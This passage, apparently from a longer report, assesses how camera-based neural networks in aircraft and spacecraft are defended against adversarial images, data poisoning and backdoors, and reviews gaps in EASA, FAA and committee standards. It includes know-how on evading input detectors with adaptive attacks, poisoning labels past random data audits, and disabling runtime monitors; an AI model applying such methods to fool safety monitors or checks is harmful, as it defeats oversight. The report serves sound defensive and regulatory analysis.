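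Ford and colleagues found that training on random noise, like adversarial training, made a network significantly worse at classifying CIFAR-10 images with severe fog. Noise training gave better overall accuracy on corrupted images than adversarial training did, although adversarial training was better with blur. A developer who uses either method would have to add hazy images to the training set and measure accuracy on them separately.

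Measurements of accuracy on unaltered, corrupted and attacked images are harder to find for object detectors than for classifiers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests detectors on all three, but found only two methods trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard image dataset.

### Rejecting abnormal inputs

An input detector scores each image for abnormality, and the system rejects any that score above a threshold. One method, feature squeezing, compares the network's answers for the original image and a simplified version. If the two answers differ a lot, the original image is suspect. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, describes two ways to simplify an image: reducing the number of colours and smoothing out differences between neighbouring pixels.

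Suppose the program reduces 256 brightness levels to 8, each 32 steps wide. A disturbance of 2 steps then disappears from all pixels except those near the border between two levels. An attacker can get past this with larger changes, but these are easier to see. The reduction can also erase a distant aircraft that is only 5 steps darker than the sky. Brink and colleagues warn that developers need to check such methods for lost information as well as for their effect on attacks.

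*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a network for camera-based landing. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the operational design domain, another checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a third is meant to detect images on which this network is likely to be wrong. The experiment takes 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways and applies brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise at three strengths. These changes do not affect position or attitude, so the first monitor cannot detect them.

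Even an accurate detector may reject too many harmless inputs. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that, in a test with harmless Gaussian noise, its attack detector had an accuracy of 96.43%, a precision of 0.97 (the share of alarms that are real) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of attacks that cause an alarm). If half the test images were attacked, these figures imply that the detector flagged about 3% of the harmless ones.

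At one image a second, that rate would produce more than 100 false alarms per flight hour. If one image in a million were under attack, only about one alarm in 31,000 would be genuine. The paper concludes that its method does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but its supporting figures cover only Gaussian noise, not conditions such as fog.

When the system rejects an image, it also loses the detection, which is hazardous for a fully autonomous aircraft on a collision course even if the system gives a warning. An attacker may therefore succeed just by triggering the warning.

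### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Against an input detector, the attacker looks for a disturbance that causes the network to make an error while keeping the detector's abnormality score below its threshold.

A simplified example shows how an attacker may avoid a detector while keeping most of the attack's effect on the network. Suppose that small changes to an image reduce the network's score for "aircraft" fastest in one direction in image space and raise the detector's alarm score fastest in another, and that the angle between the two directions is 53 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.6. An attacker who ignores the detector moves along the first direction, which raises the alarm score by 60% of the most that a change of that size could. An attacker who knows the detector moves at right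 angles to the second direction, while staying as close to the first as possible. The alarm score then stays the same, and the attack keeps √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of its effect on the network.

A detector can be good at spotting unfamiliar aircraft and useless against an attacker who has its weights. An air taxi with eight rotors differs from the training images, but its designers did not choose those differences to avoid the ones the detector measures, as an attacker would. Real detectors are not linear, so the attacker has to search for a suitable disturbance step by step, but a camera image can be altered in many ways.

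Researchers have broken many published defences this way. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detectors in 2017. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked by hiding or distorting the gradient, the information about which pixel changes increase the loss. They broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13 defences, most of which had already undergone some kind of adaptive test. Brink and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around a hidden gradient by training a substitute network and attacking that.

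Researchers now usually test robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The choice of test can greatly change the result. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network, trained against a single-step attack with a budget of 8/255, that correctly classified 84.89% of unaltered images and 0.00% of those altered by AutoAttack. Another network scored 51.31% against projected gradient descent with 50 steps, but 42.43% against AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a similar gap for a robust ImageNet network, which scored 48.4% against a hundred-step attack and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

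AutoAttack is not adaptive, because it runs the same four attacks against every defence. If the system includes a separate detector, evaluators have to write an attack that targets the model and the detector together.

*ODPure* (2026) presents a defence for object detectors and tests it against an attack chosen to defeat it. The defence is meant to stop backdoors, a form of data poisoning in which a patch in the image triggers wrong outputs. It works by corrupting the image with random noise, so the developers tried a plain white patch, which noise barely affects. In one test the patch reduced the detector's score to 4.5 out of 100, and the defence restored it only partly, to 44.6. In another, where the patch was meant to make the detector miss objects, the attack succeeded 44.0% of the time despite the defence. These results are disappointing, but they are more useful to an assessor than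 a high score against attackers who don't know about the defence.

Industrial test procedures may not account for attackers who adapt to the tests. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the process used by Confiance.ai, a French research programme. An engineer sets the largest acceptable drop in performance, applies a disturbance to the test data and checks whether the drop stays within the limit. The tools imitate camera vibration and dead rows of pixels, and also run standard attacks such as projected gradient descent. A fixed list of tests suits vibration, but an attacker can choose attacks outside the list, so passing it gives only an upper limit on how robust the network is to attack. The programme has tried the process on welding inspection and other industrial tasks but keeps the results confidential.

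### Two ESA projects on attack detection

Researchers at City, University of London tested attack detectors for spacecraft in ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024). The first task was approaching another satellite. Their detector uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the network's output. A second network learned to distinguish these estimates for attacked images from those for normal ones.

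| Test of the satellite approach | Average detection accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Three simulated approaches | 99.21% |
| Laboratory photographs, altered in the computer | 96.29% |
| Laboratory target with the disturbance projected onto it | 80% |

All these attacks used the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that Wang and colleagues used against their pose estimator, and the detector was trained on attacks of this kind. ESA reports no test with an attacker who tries to keep the SHAP values normal, so the figures are little evidence of how well the detector would catch adaptive attacks. ESA also gives no separate false-alarm rate.

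The second task was a simulated landing on Mars, in which the best detector had to deal with unfamiliar situations as well as attacks. It was right 97.89% of the time when the attack continued until touchdown. When an attack lasted only 30 time steps and left the lander in a position it had never met in training, accuracy fell to 92.92%. The weakest attacks, with a change of 1/255, were the hardest to detect, but the lander touched down successfully in all of those runs, so missing them did no harm, whereas a needless rejection might have. The project did not examine in detail what a spacecraft should do after detecting an attack.

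The other project, ESA's *Robust machine learning systems for dependable space applications*, aimed to detect and reject adversarial images in critical systems. The German company e:fs TechHub led it. The plan was to treat a trained network as a black box, determine how much distortion it tolerates, and build an engineering model on representative space hardware. Suggested uses included rover guidance, star tracking and collision avoidance.

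The now-closed project reached technology readiness level 5 of 9, meaning its technology was tested in a relevant environment. ESA's public record gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or list of attacks. Panagiotopoulos, Turnwald and colleagues (2023) presented the work at a conference that October, under the title *Robust Machine Learning Systems For Dependable Space Applications*, but the conference site has no slides or paper. Without this information, nobody outside the project can judge how well the rejection method works.

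### Comparing sensors and models

A cross-check compares the learned component's output with a second estimate of the same quantity. On approach, for example, ordinary software could compare the runway position estimated from camera images with one calculated from satellite navigation and a stored map, and reject the camera-based estimate if the two differ by too much.

The threshold determines both the false alarm rate and how far an attacker can shift the camera's estimate without detection. Suppose the camera and satellite errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 metres. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of 5 metres. A threshold of 15 metres rejects 0.27% of good estimates, or about ten an hour at one comparison a second. A threshold of 25 metres reduces false alarms to one in roughly 485 hours, but lets an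 attacker shift the camera's estimate further before rejection becomes likely.

Sensors that work in different ways are harder to fool at the same time. Paint that hides an aircraft from a camera does not hide it from radar. In the umbrella attack on drones, the shrinking box suggested that the person was far away, while a laser rangefinder would have shown the person getting closer. With only two sensors, however, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. In a region with frequent satellite spoofing, for example, the runway check would reject correct camera estimates.

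Comparing several networks on the same image is cheaper because it needs no new sensor. Brink and colleagues describe systems in which several models vote, so an attacker has to find one disturbance that works on most of them. This is difficult for an attacker without the weights, because attacks made for one model often work poorly on another, as the umbrella patterns did. But an attacker with all the weights can add up the networks' losses and optimise the disturbance against the sum. Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that combining several weak defences, including versions of feature squeezing, did not stop an adaptive attacker.

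Voting also does little about an ordinary gap in the training data. If none of the networks saw an air taxi in training, they may all miss one. The method in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* looks for contradictions between tasks, but it has a similar limit when all the tasks depend on one camera.

### Simplex and ASTM F3269

After rejecting an output, the system needs another way to control the aircraft. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, a design that pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse fully. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over at the next opportunity. The complex controller stays in control until this check fails, when a switch hands control to the simple one.

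For example, an aircraft might taxi at 5 metres per second with the runway edge 10 metres from the centreline. If the simple function brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 6.25 metres to stop. Allowing another half second for the next check and for the brakes to act adds 2.5 metres, for a total of 8.75 metres. If the aircraft can never point more than 30 degrees away from the centreline, even when the network steers as badly as possible during that half second, it moves sideways by at most half that distance, or about 4.4 metres. If the monitor's position may also be wrong by 1 metre, the aircraft must start braking when its measured distance from the centreline reaches 4.6 metres.

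This limit holds whatever the steering network outputs, so it covers poisoned training data, flipped weights and altered images without requiring any proof about the weights. The monitor would also cause few needless stops in normal taxiing. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the aircraft settled within about a metre of the centreline with undisturbed images, although the monitor would have immediately ended the runs that started 5 metres off.

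ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the same idea to aircraft and calls it run-time assurance. The first edition, in 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened its scope. The standard allows a complex function that conventional methods cannot fully assure, provided that a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions keep its behaviour within safe bounds. The developer must assure the monitor, switch and recovery functions to the level that the hazard requires.

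The guarantee depends on the monitor having the aircraft's correct position. One version of the monitor could calculate the position from the same camera with ordinary software, and another could use satellite navigation.

| Event | Monitor uses the same camera | Monitor uses satellite navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped weights in the steering network | Stops the aircraft in time | Stops the aircraft in time |
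| False painted lines that mislead the network and the monitor's software | May not notice the drift | Stops the aircraft in time |
| False satellite position, correct steering | No effect | May stop the aircraft needlessly |
| False satellite position, wrong steering | Stops the aircraft in time | May not notice the drift |

The complex function must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. If both run on one computer and malware in the complex function can overwrite the monitor's memory, the calculation above is invalid.

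Braking works as a fallback because a stopped aircraft on a taxiway is fairly safe. On final approach, the nearest equivalent is a go-around, which uses fuel and sends the aircraft back into traffic, so false alarms do more harm there.

Simplex suits steering better than detection. Its monitor can measure an aircraft's distance from the centreline without relying on the steering network, but it can identify an aircraft missed by the detector only if another sensor picks it up. Existing collision-avoidance equipment could do this when the other aircraft carries a compatible device, but the detector is most useful when the other aircraft has no such device.

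### Safety Nets

A Safety Net is a stored set of corrections for mistakes found in a network before flight. Christensen and colleagues built one each for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified collision-avoidance systems. In both, a large table gives the right advisory for every point on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. The developer trains networks to reproduce the table, runs them on every grid point and stores the table's advisory wherever they get it wrong. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for a stored correction. If there is none, it uses the network's answer.

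Every error at a grid point therefore has a correction, however bad the network is. A worse network only needs more storage.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of advisories, at one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

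Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of these two Safety Nets with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes), and note that a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. But a Safety Net returns only the best advisory at the nearest grid point, and the last row, calculated from the number of points, shows that a plain list could do the same in less space. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format to shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB. The network would be more useful at full scale, where they estimate about 1.2 billion points for each part of ACAS Xu. They have not built a Safety Net of that size and say it would be considerably larger than these two.

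Answers took less than 50 microseconds on average on a desktop processor, fast enough for ACAS X, which needs about one a second.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. The angles in HorizontalCAS are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, this shifts its calculated position sideways by as much as 1,650 feet. The original tables reduce such errors by interpolating between neighbouring points, but the new version does not interpolate. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers used formal proofs to cover the whole space between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

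The method should cope with ordinary data poisoning, because the check against the table finds every wrong advisory at a grid point, whatever its cause. But it only works if the network in flight is identical to the one the developer checked. If radiation flips a weight after the check, the network may make new mistakes that have no stored corrections. A network like those of Szász and colleagues could also pass the check on the developer's workstation and still give wrong advisories on the flight computer, so the developer would have to repeat the check on the flight computer or one with identical arithmetic.

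Like a proof about the network, a Safety Net does not protect against a false position. It will also reproduce any needless alerts in the table. This matters because Christensen and colleagues name frequent false alerts as a weakness of TCAS II, the system ACAS X is meant to replace.

None of this would work for the aircraft detector, because it has no table of right answers and there are more possible images of a single tile than any computer could check.

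## Aviation rules and committees

A manufacturer can put a runtime monitor, a Safety Net or any other safeguard into commercial service only if an aviation authority such as EASA or the FAA accepts the evidence for it. Both authorities rely on standards written by committees of engineers from manufacturers, airlines and the authorities. Most of these standards have two numbers because an American body (RTCA or SAE International) and a European one (EUROCAE) publish the same text. For example, DO-178C is also ED-12C.

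Safety and security each have their own committee. A third committee, on artificial intelligence, is writing the first standard for learned components and has left security out of it for now.

### Safety standards

ARP4754B covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. Engineers use it to turn the severity of each failure condition into a development assurance level (DAL) and to pass requirements down to individual pieces of equipment. DO-178C covers the software and sets objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. More objectives apply at higher DALs.

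| Worst failure condition | DAL | DO-178C objectives | Code coverage required of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Branch |
| Major | C | 62 | Statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | None |

Since a single image exercises nearly all of a neural network's code, the last column makes little practical difference for a network. Authorities therefore need another kind of evidence, and until they agree on it they are keeping learned components out of the higher levels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no learned components at DAL A or B.

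This limit affects the aircraft detector even when it only advises a pilot. Its worst failure condition in that role is hazardous, which corresponds to DAL B. ARP4754B normally lets a manufacturer develop two independent parts at DAL C instead, provided that either one can prevent the failure alone. The second part might be a receiver for signals from other aircraft, but a receiver cannot detect an aircraft that sends no signal, which is when the detector is most useful. EASA refuses to lower the level of a learned component just because it belongs to a larger system. If EASA applies this strictly, the manufacturer cannot use the two-part arrangement for the detector.

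### Security rules for aircraft

EASA added CS 25.1319 to its certification rules for large aeroplanes in 2020. Manufacturers must protect equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. They have to identify and assess the security risks, reduce them where necessary, and give the airline instructions for maintaining the protections.

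EASA accepts two security standards as a way to comply. DO-326 sets out the process, and DO-356 gives the methods, including the SALs. DO-356 also describes refutation, in which evaluators try to defeat a protection. DO-178C has no close equivalent, because its tests are based on requirements rather than on what an attacker might do. If an applicant presented an input detector as a security protection, evaluators could use the adaptive attacks that broke many published defences as part of refutation.

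The revisions now in use are DO-326B and DO-356A, according to EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026). It announces ER-042, a July 2026 report that answers industry's questions about applying the two standards. The announcement does not mention learned components. The RTCA and EUROCAE security committees planned to start on DO-356B, the next revision of DO-356A, only after finishing the report, according to the minutes of their December meeting, *EUROCAE WG-72 Meeting #83 / RTCA SC-216 Meeting #74 Joint Plenary* (2025).

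The FAA proposed a matching US rule, 14 C.F.R. § 25.1319, in August 2024. At the December 2025 meeting, it said it planned to bring the rule into force late in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed the timing to a government shutdown. Until then, the FAA imposes special conditions with the same content as CS 25.1319 on individual designs, so the date affects a large aeroplane's paperwork more than its protection. Canada planned to adopt the rule within about six months of the FAA, and Brazil planned to consider it.

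According to the minutes, the FAA and EASA use DO-355A, which covers security after an aircraft enters service, very differently. The FAA expects an airline to submit a completed checklist based on the standard. EASA regards it as a collection of measures that an airline applies only if the manufacturer asks for them.

### Security rules for organisations

CS 25.1319 applies to aircraft designs, while a second set of European rules, Part-IS, applies to the organisations that design, build, maintain and operate aircraft. According to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, these organisations must run an information security management system, a permanent procedure for finding and reducing security risks that could affect aviation safety. EASA gives the starting dates as 16 October 2025 for the regulation covering design and production organisations and airports, and 22 February 2026 for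 the one covering groups such as airlines and maintenance companies.

Part-IS could do a lot to prevent data poisoning. If a manufacturer keeps the detector's training images on its own servers, it has to consider who could alter them and how that would affect the aircraft. The rules apply less directly if a small company without a design approval trains the network. The manufacturer then has to manage the risk through its contract with that company, and may never see the servers.

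### Is paint an electronic interaction?

CS 25.1319 covers unauthorised electronic interactions with the aircraft, which makes it harder to apply to evasion than to poisoning. Replacing the detector's weights file is clearly such an interaction. It is less clear that painting a pattern on another aircraft counts, because the attacker does not touch the victim's systems and needs no authorisation to appear in a camera's view. The guidance on electronic interactions includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

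A security engineer could reasonably argue that the pattern is forged data received through a camera, since it exploits the way the software processes its input. But when the rule was written, hardly any aircraft system depended on recognising objects in images, so nobody needed to settle the question. An applicant could make a fairly good textual argument for excluding the painted aircraft from its security assessment.

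The safety assessment doesn't clearly include it either, because it deals with failures, errors and environmental conditions whose frequency engineers can estimate.

### The warning of February 2024

Security engineers were already worried about the gap when the artificial intelligence committee was drafting its standard. In *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade association, warned that the standards in preparation protected against unintentional errors but not against deliberate attack. Two of the three members of the paper's working group, from GE Aerospace and Honeywell, also attended the security committees' meeting in December 2025.

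They argue that existing safety and security standards may protect the software on the aircraft, but that a learned component's behaviour also depends on its training data and on the computers used to train it.

The subcommittee describes several threats that current guidance does not cover. They include data poisoning, a milder version in which the attacker adds a bias to the output, and extracting the model from the aircraft to study it. Another is model bypassing, where the attacker creates conditions in which the system does not use the model. An attacker could bypass the aircraft detector by making its runtime monitor reject every image, so the monitor is itself a potential target.

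Ground systems were in a worse position because in 2024 DO-278A, the standard for air traffic control software, had no security counterpart, although the planned machine-learning standard was to cover air traffic control too. The subcommittee also pointed to tasks that a licensed person does today without certified software, such as some maintenance work. If a model takes over such a task, there may be no existing approval process in which to review its security.

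It recommended that the committee address all this in the first issue of the standard and treat protecting training data as part of learning assurance. Its reasons were commercial as well as safety-related. Without guidance, a developer may be unable to show that a product meets the security rules, and an authority cannot approve a product without that evidence. Leaving security out to save time could therefore delay the products the standard was meant to make possible.

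### The draft machine-learning standard

The artificial intelligence committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, began work in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the committee's draft as of August 2025. The scope of the first issue excluded information security and human factors.

The first issue is also limited to supervised learning, in which the developer supplies the right answer for every training example, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than DAL C or the equivalent levels for ground software. Developers therefore cannot use it for a function assessed at DAL B, which would exclude the advisory version of the aircraft detector unless its manufacturer found an acceptable way to lower the level.

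The committee says these limits are meant to keep the risks of a new technology out of aircraft while experience with it accumulates. It also wanted to leave the existing standards unchanged. The draft adds a layer between the system standard and the software standard, in which the developer manages the data, designs and trains the model, and verifies it. DO-178C then applies to the code as usual.

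The draft leaves out security and assumes that sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links fail at random. This assumption covers a cosmic ray that flips an arbitrary bit in the weights, but not an attacker who can disable an image network by flipping only 13 chosen bits, or one who controls what the sensor sees.

The committee responded to the problem in July 2025 by approving a new subgroup, SG-9, to study information security for learned components, though the Aerospace Industries Association had asked for a different response. A month later SG-9 was still working on its charter and planned to begin by comparing existing guidance with what learned components need.

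An October 2026 copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with its target date moved from June 2026 to 31 December 2026. A draft report assessing information security concerns has the same target date. Reports on reinforcement learning and on worked examples should follow by the end of June 2027.

A report on concerns contains no objectives that an applicant must meet. For safety, the committee also published a statement of concerns first, in April 2021. If it meets its current target, the standard will follow five years and eight months after that statement. Security guidance could take less time because DO-326 and DO-356 already exist, but the first issue of the machine-learning standard will almost certainly not include it.

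### EASA's learning assurance

EASA has set out what it expects from applicants in concept papers, without waiting for the standard. It can apply these papers to an individual project through special conditions or a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will resolve a particular question.

Learning assurance is the largest part. Its full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, requires a specified level of performance along with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing well on new data from the intended conditions. The developer has to do the following, among other things:

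- define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data means for the project, and check the data against that definition;
- choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions;
- give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data;
- keep records that link each version of the model to its data and training run;
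- show that converting the model for the flight computer does not degrade it.

These requirements would help with some attacks. Records of data and training runs would let an investigator trace a suspicious batch of images to its supplier. Checks on the converted model could reveal a network that behaves differently on the flight computer, if the tests trigger the difference.

But a data check that catches ordinary mistakes can easily miss poisoning. Suppose the detector has a million training images, and an attacker has mislabelled 200 images of helicopters that carry a particular logo. Those images are 0.02% of the data, an error rate that would look excellent in a report on data quality. Reviewers check 1,000 labels at random. If ordinary mistakes affect 2% of the labels, the reviewers will find about 20. They have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the poisoned images, and they would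 probably correct one as another mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, they would need to check about 15,000 labels.

EASA's approach to the training computers leaves a similar weakness. A developer who relies on the training process as evidence has to qualify the training tools, much as aviation developers already do for tools that generate or check code. EASA prefers developers to rely on this environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. This makes sense for ordinary errors, because how a model was trained does not matter if it passes thorough tests. But a poisoned model can pass the same tests, since the attacker chose a trigger that they were unlikely to contain. The safety evidence then does little to protect the training environment, which the Aerospace Industries Association identified as one of the two sources of risk.

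The meaning of robustness is also unsettled. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as resilience to noise and small disturbances, and acceptable behaviour in abnormal conditions. A developer could demonstrate this with random noise and simulated fog, without testing the system against adversarial attacks.

### EASA's security objectives

The information security section of EASA's 2024 concept paper covers deliberate attack. An applicant should identify the added security risks from machine learning that could affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and verify that the protections work. These steps also apply to the data sets, so data poisoning is within scope.

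The section takes up about three of the paper's 283 pages, compared with 38 for learning assurance. EASA said the paper as a whole was not yet definitive or detailed guidance. It expected further means of compliance to come from research, the artificial intelligence committee and the security committees. In August 2025, the artificial intelligence committee excluded security from its first issue. The security committees' minutes from December 2025 cover many subjects but record no work by those committees on learned components.

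In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or knowledge) and advanced automation, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA's announcement does not list information security among the additions.

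The missing detail is more serious with advanced automation, because a fully autonomous aircraft lacks one of the few safeguards that a painted pattern does not affect, a pilot who looks out of the window.

### The proposed European rule

The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is now turning them into rules. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal focuses on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA still had to respond to the comments in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

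According to the minutes of the security committees' meeting, the NPA does not cover cybersecurity. The descriptions by AIN and Ryan are consistent with this, as neither lists security among the main subjects. The minutes also record that EASA was considering security measures for the data sets used to build machine-learning models. However, the minutes only briefly summarize a spoken update, so the proposed text would be better evidence.

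The omission is surprising because EASA says the proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which contains an article on robustness and cybersecurity. EASA may consider CS 25.1319 and Part-IS sufficient. The minutes suggest this, since according to them the second proposal will add requirements for organisations and "hence no IS related requirements", where IS presumably means information security. However, EASA lists Part-IS among the regulations in its plan for the AI rules, so it could still change Part-IS later.

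EASA's more recent account of its approach is similar. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, organises the subject into AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Security is not one of these themes, but EASA does suggest that authorities ask how the applicant protected its data sets and how it will detect cyber threats after the system enters service. These are good questions, but the paper gives no standard for judging the answers.

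### The FAA and a cruise-level adviser

EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products, whereas the FAA prefers to start with individual products and generalise later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap calls for small steps, beginning with low-risk functions and models that do not change in service. When existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones in an issue paper, which plays much the same role as EASA's certification review item.

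Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the best-known case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. (Cofer, a co-author, works for Collins.) Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing with a small neural network. It described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results to the FAA, and Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show that the function meets the rules. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

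This is an important precedent because an authority accepted a way to certify a neural network within existing rules. It is also about the easiest case available. The function is DAL D, for which DO-178C requires no code coverage, and the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins also had the original algorithm, so its engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any test input, which nobody can do for a camera image of the sky.

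Security is easier here too. The network does not sense the outside world, so an attacker would have to alter its data or its weights, and ordinary protections apply to both. The account of the issue paper includes no security evidence, and an equipment-level approval would not necessarily require any. At the December 2025 meeting, Honeywell said there was general confusion about how to apply the security standards to equipment approvals. EASA replied that, under its version of these approvals, security work is voluntary unless the equipment standard names a threat. A supplier who does the work anyway has difficulty getting credit for it, because many of the security objectives apply to the whole aircraft. Most of the security work is therefore left to the manufacturer that installs the equipment, possibly without access to the training data.

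The FAA has its own doubts about the draft machine-learning standard. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants requirements, and evidence that the model meets them, for six characteristics:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones;
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error in use;
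- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the permitted inputs.

Guarding against an attacker requires both records of the development process and tests of the finished model. Good records could expose tampering with the training images, which tests are likely to miss. They cannot show whether a painted pattern fools the network, so testers have to attack the finished model to find out.

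Sensitivity is the characteristic closest to adversarial robustness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA defines it as the change in output for a disturbance of the input. This definition does not specify the kind of disturbance, so an applicant could report either the average change under noise or the worst change an attacker could cause. Expected error is clearly an average, so it is of little use for assessing the effect of attacks.

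EASA wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking, so its main concern about the draft is the date. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that developers will have to certify products twice if the authorities do not converge. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing US–EU agreement on accepting each other's findings.

### Has EASA approved a traffic detector?

Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that EASA and Daedalean had completed joint projects on visual landing guidance and traffic detection. The projects helped EASA develop its guidance but did not certify a product.

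Bezzecchi and colleagues say that several manufacturers and suppliers had submitted AI applications to EASA, which was expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but they do not name the products. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists its recent AI work as guidance, the proposed rule, research on approval methods and a survey on ethics. EASA would probably have included an approved traffic detector, although the list is not a register of certificates. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that EASA has studied such a system, but not that it has approved one.

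### For and against separate tracks

The reasons for keeping security out of the first machine-learning standard are mostly practical. The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments even without a security chapter. At the December 2025 meeting, members of the security committees worried about producing three or four documents at once, and airlines said they were struggling to secure the ground equipment that connects to their aircraft. This equipment lacks basic access control, and an attacker who can get in through it has little need for adversarial inputs. Fixing ordinary weaknesses first may well prevent more harm than adding requirements for learned components.

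Security assessments also go out of date faster than safety assessments. A draft method for airlines, presented at the same meeting, assumes that they will repeat the assessment every six months. It rates the likelihood of a threat by the attacker's capability and makes no allowance for advances in technology, partly because the assessments are so frequent. If the development standard for learned components included requirements about attacks, the committee would have to revise it whenever researchers published a better attack, and an aircraft certified under the old version might stay in service for 30 years.

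The case against is that each group can reasonably assume that another one is dealing with the problem.

| Attack on the aircraft detector | Safety standards | Aircraft security rules | Part-IS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned training images | Data checks designed for mistakes | No specific guidance | Applies if the developer holds an approval |
| Replaced weights file | Records identify the correct version | Apply on board | Applies before delivery |
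| Painted aircraft | Tests with natural disturbances | Probably do not apply | Probably does not apply |

Separate safety and security tracks work well for the replaced weights file, because the security standards were written for similar attacks and the safety team only has to identify the correct file. Part-IS partly covers poisoning, but the security staff who protect the servers may not know which 200 labels could matter, and the engineers who know the data are looking for mistakes, not deliberate changes. Neither track clearly covers the painted aircraft.

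The practical argument justifies separate documents and separate experts better than it justifies the painted aircraft's position in the table. The machine-learning standard could require the developer to send the security team a list of possible attacks and get an answer. That would take one sentence, not a 50-page chapter, and would not need frequent revision. The committee ruled out even this requirement when it placed the whole subject out of scope.

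Until the committees settle the matter, the authorities can address it one project at a time. EASA could require attack tests on a camera-based detector through a certification review item, and the FAA could do so through an issue paper. These documents are usually confidential, so the next developer would not learn what the authority had asked for. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the authorities to publish more of them for common uses of machine learning, which would give the committees worked examples before the standard's second issue.

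## Space standards and general AI law

The FAA and EASA can demand evidence about a learned component because no manufacturer may sell an airliner without a type certificate, the authority's approval of the design. Spacecraft have no such certificate. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, which they do by licensing particular launches and satellites. These licences mainly protect people other than the operator and its customers. For example, the FAA licenses a commercial launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 0.0001. If a cloud detector fails in orbit and throws away good images, only its owner and customers suffer, so a licensing authority has little reason to examine it.

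Whoever pays for the mission therefore decides most of what the developer has to prove. A space agency or commercial customer writes standards into the contract, and the supplier has to follow them. A company that builds satellites for its own use can set its own rules, subject to licence conditions and its insurer's requirements.

### The European handbook

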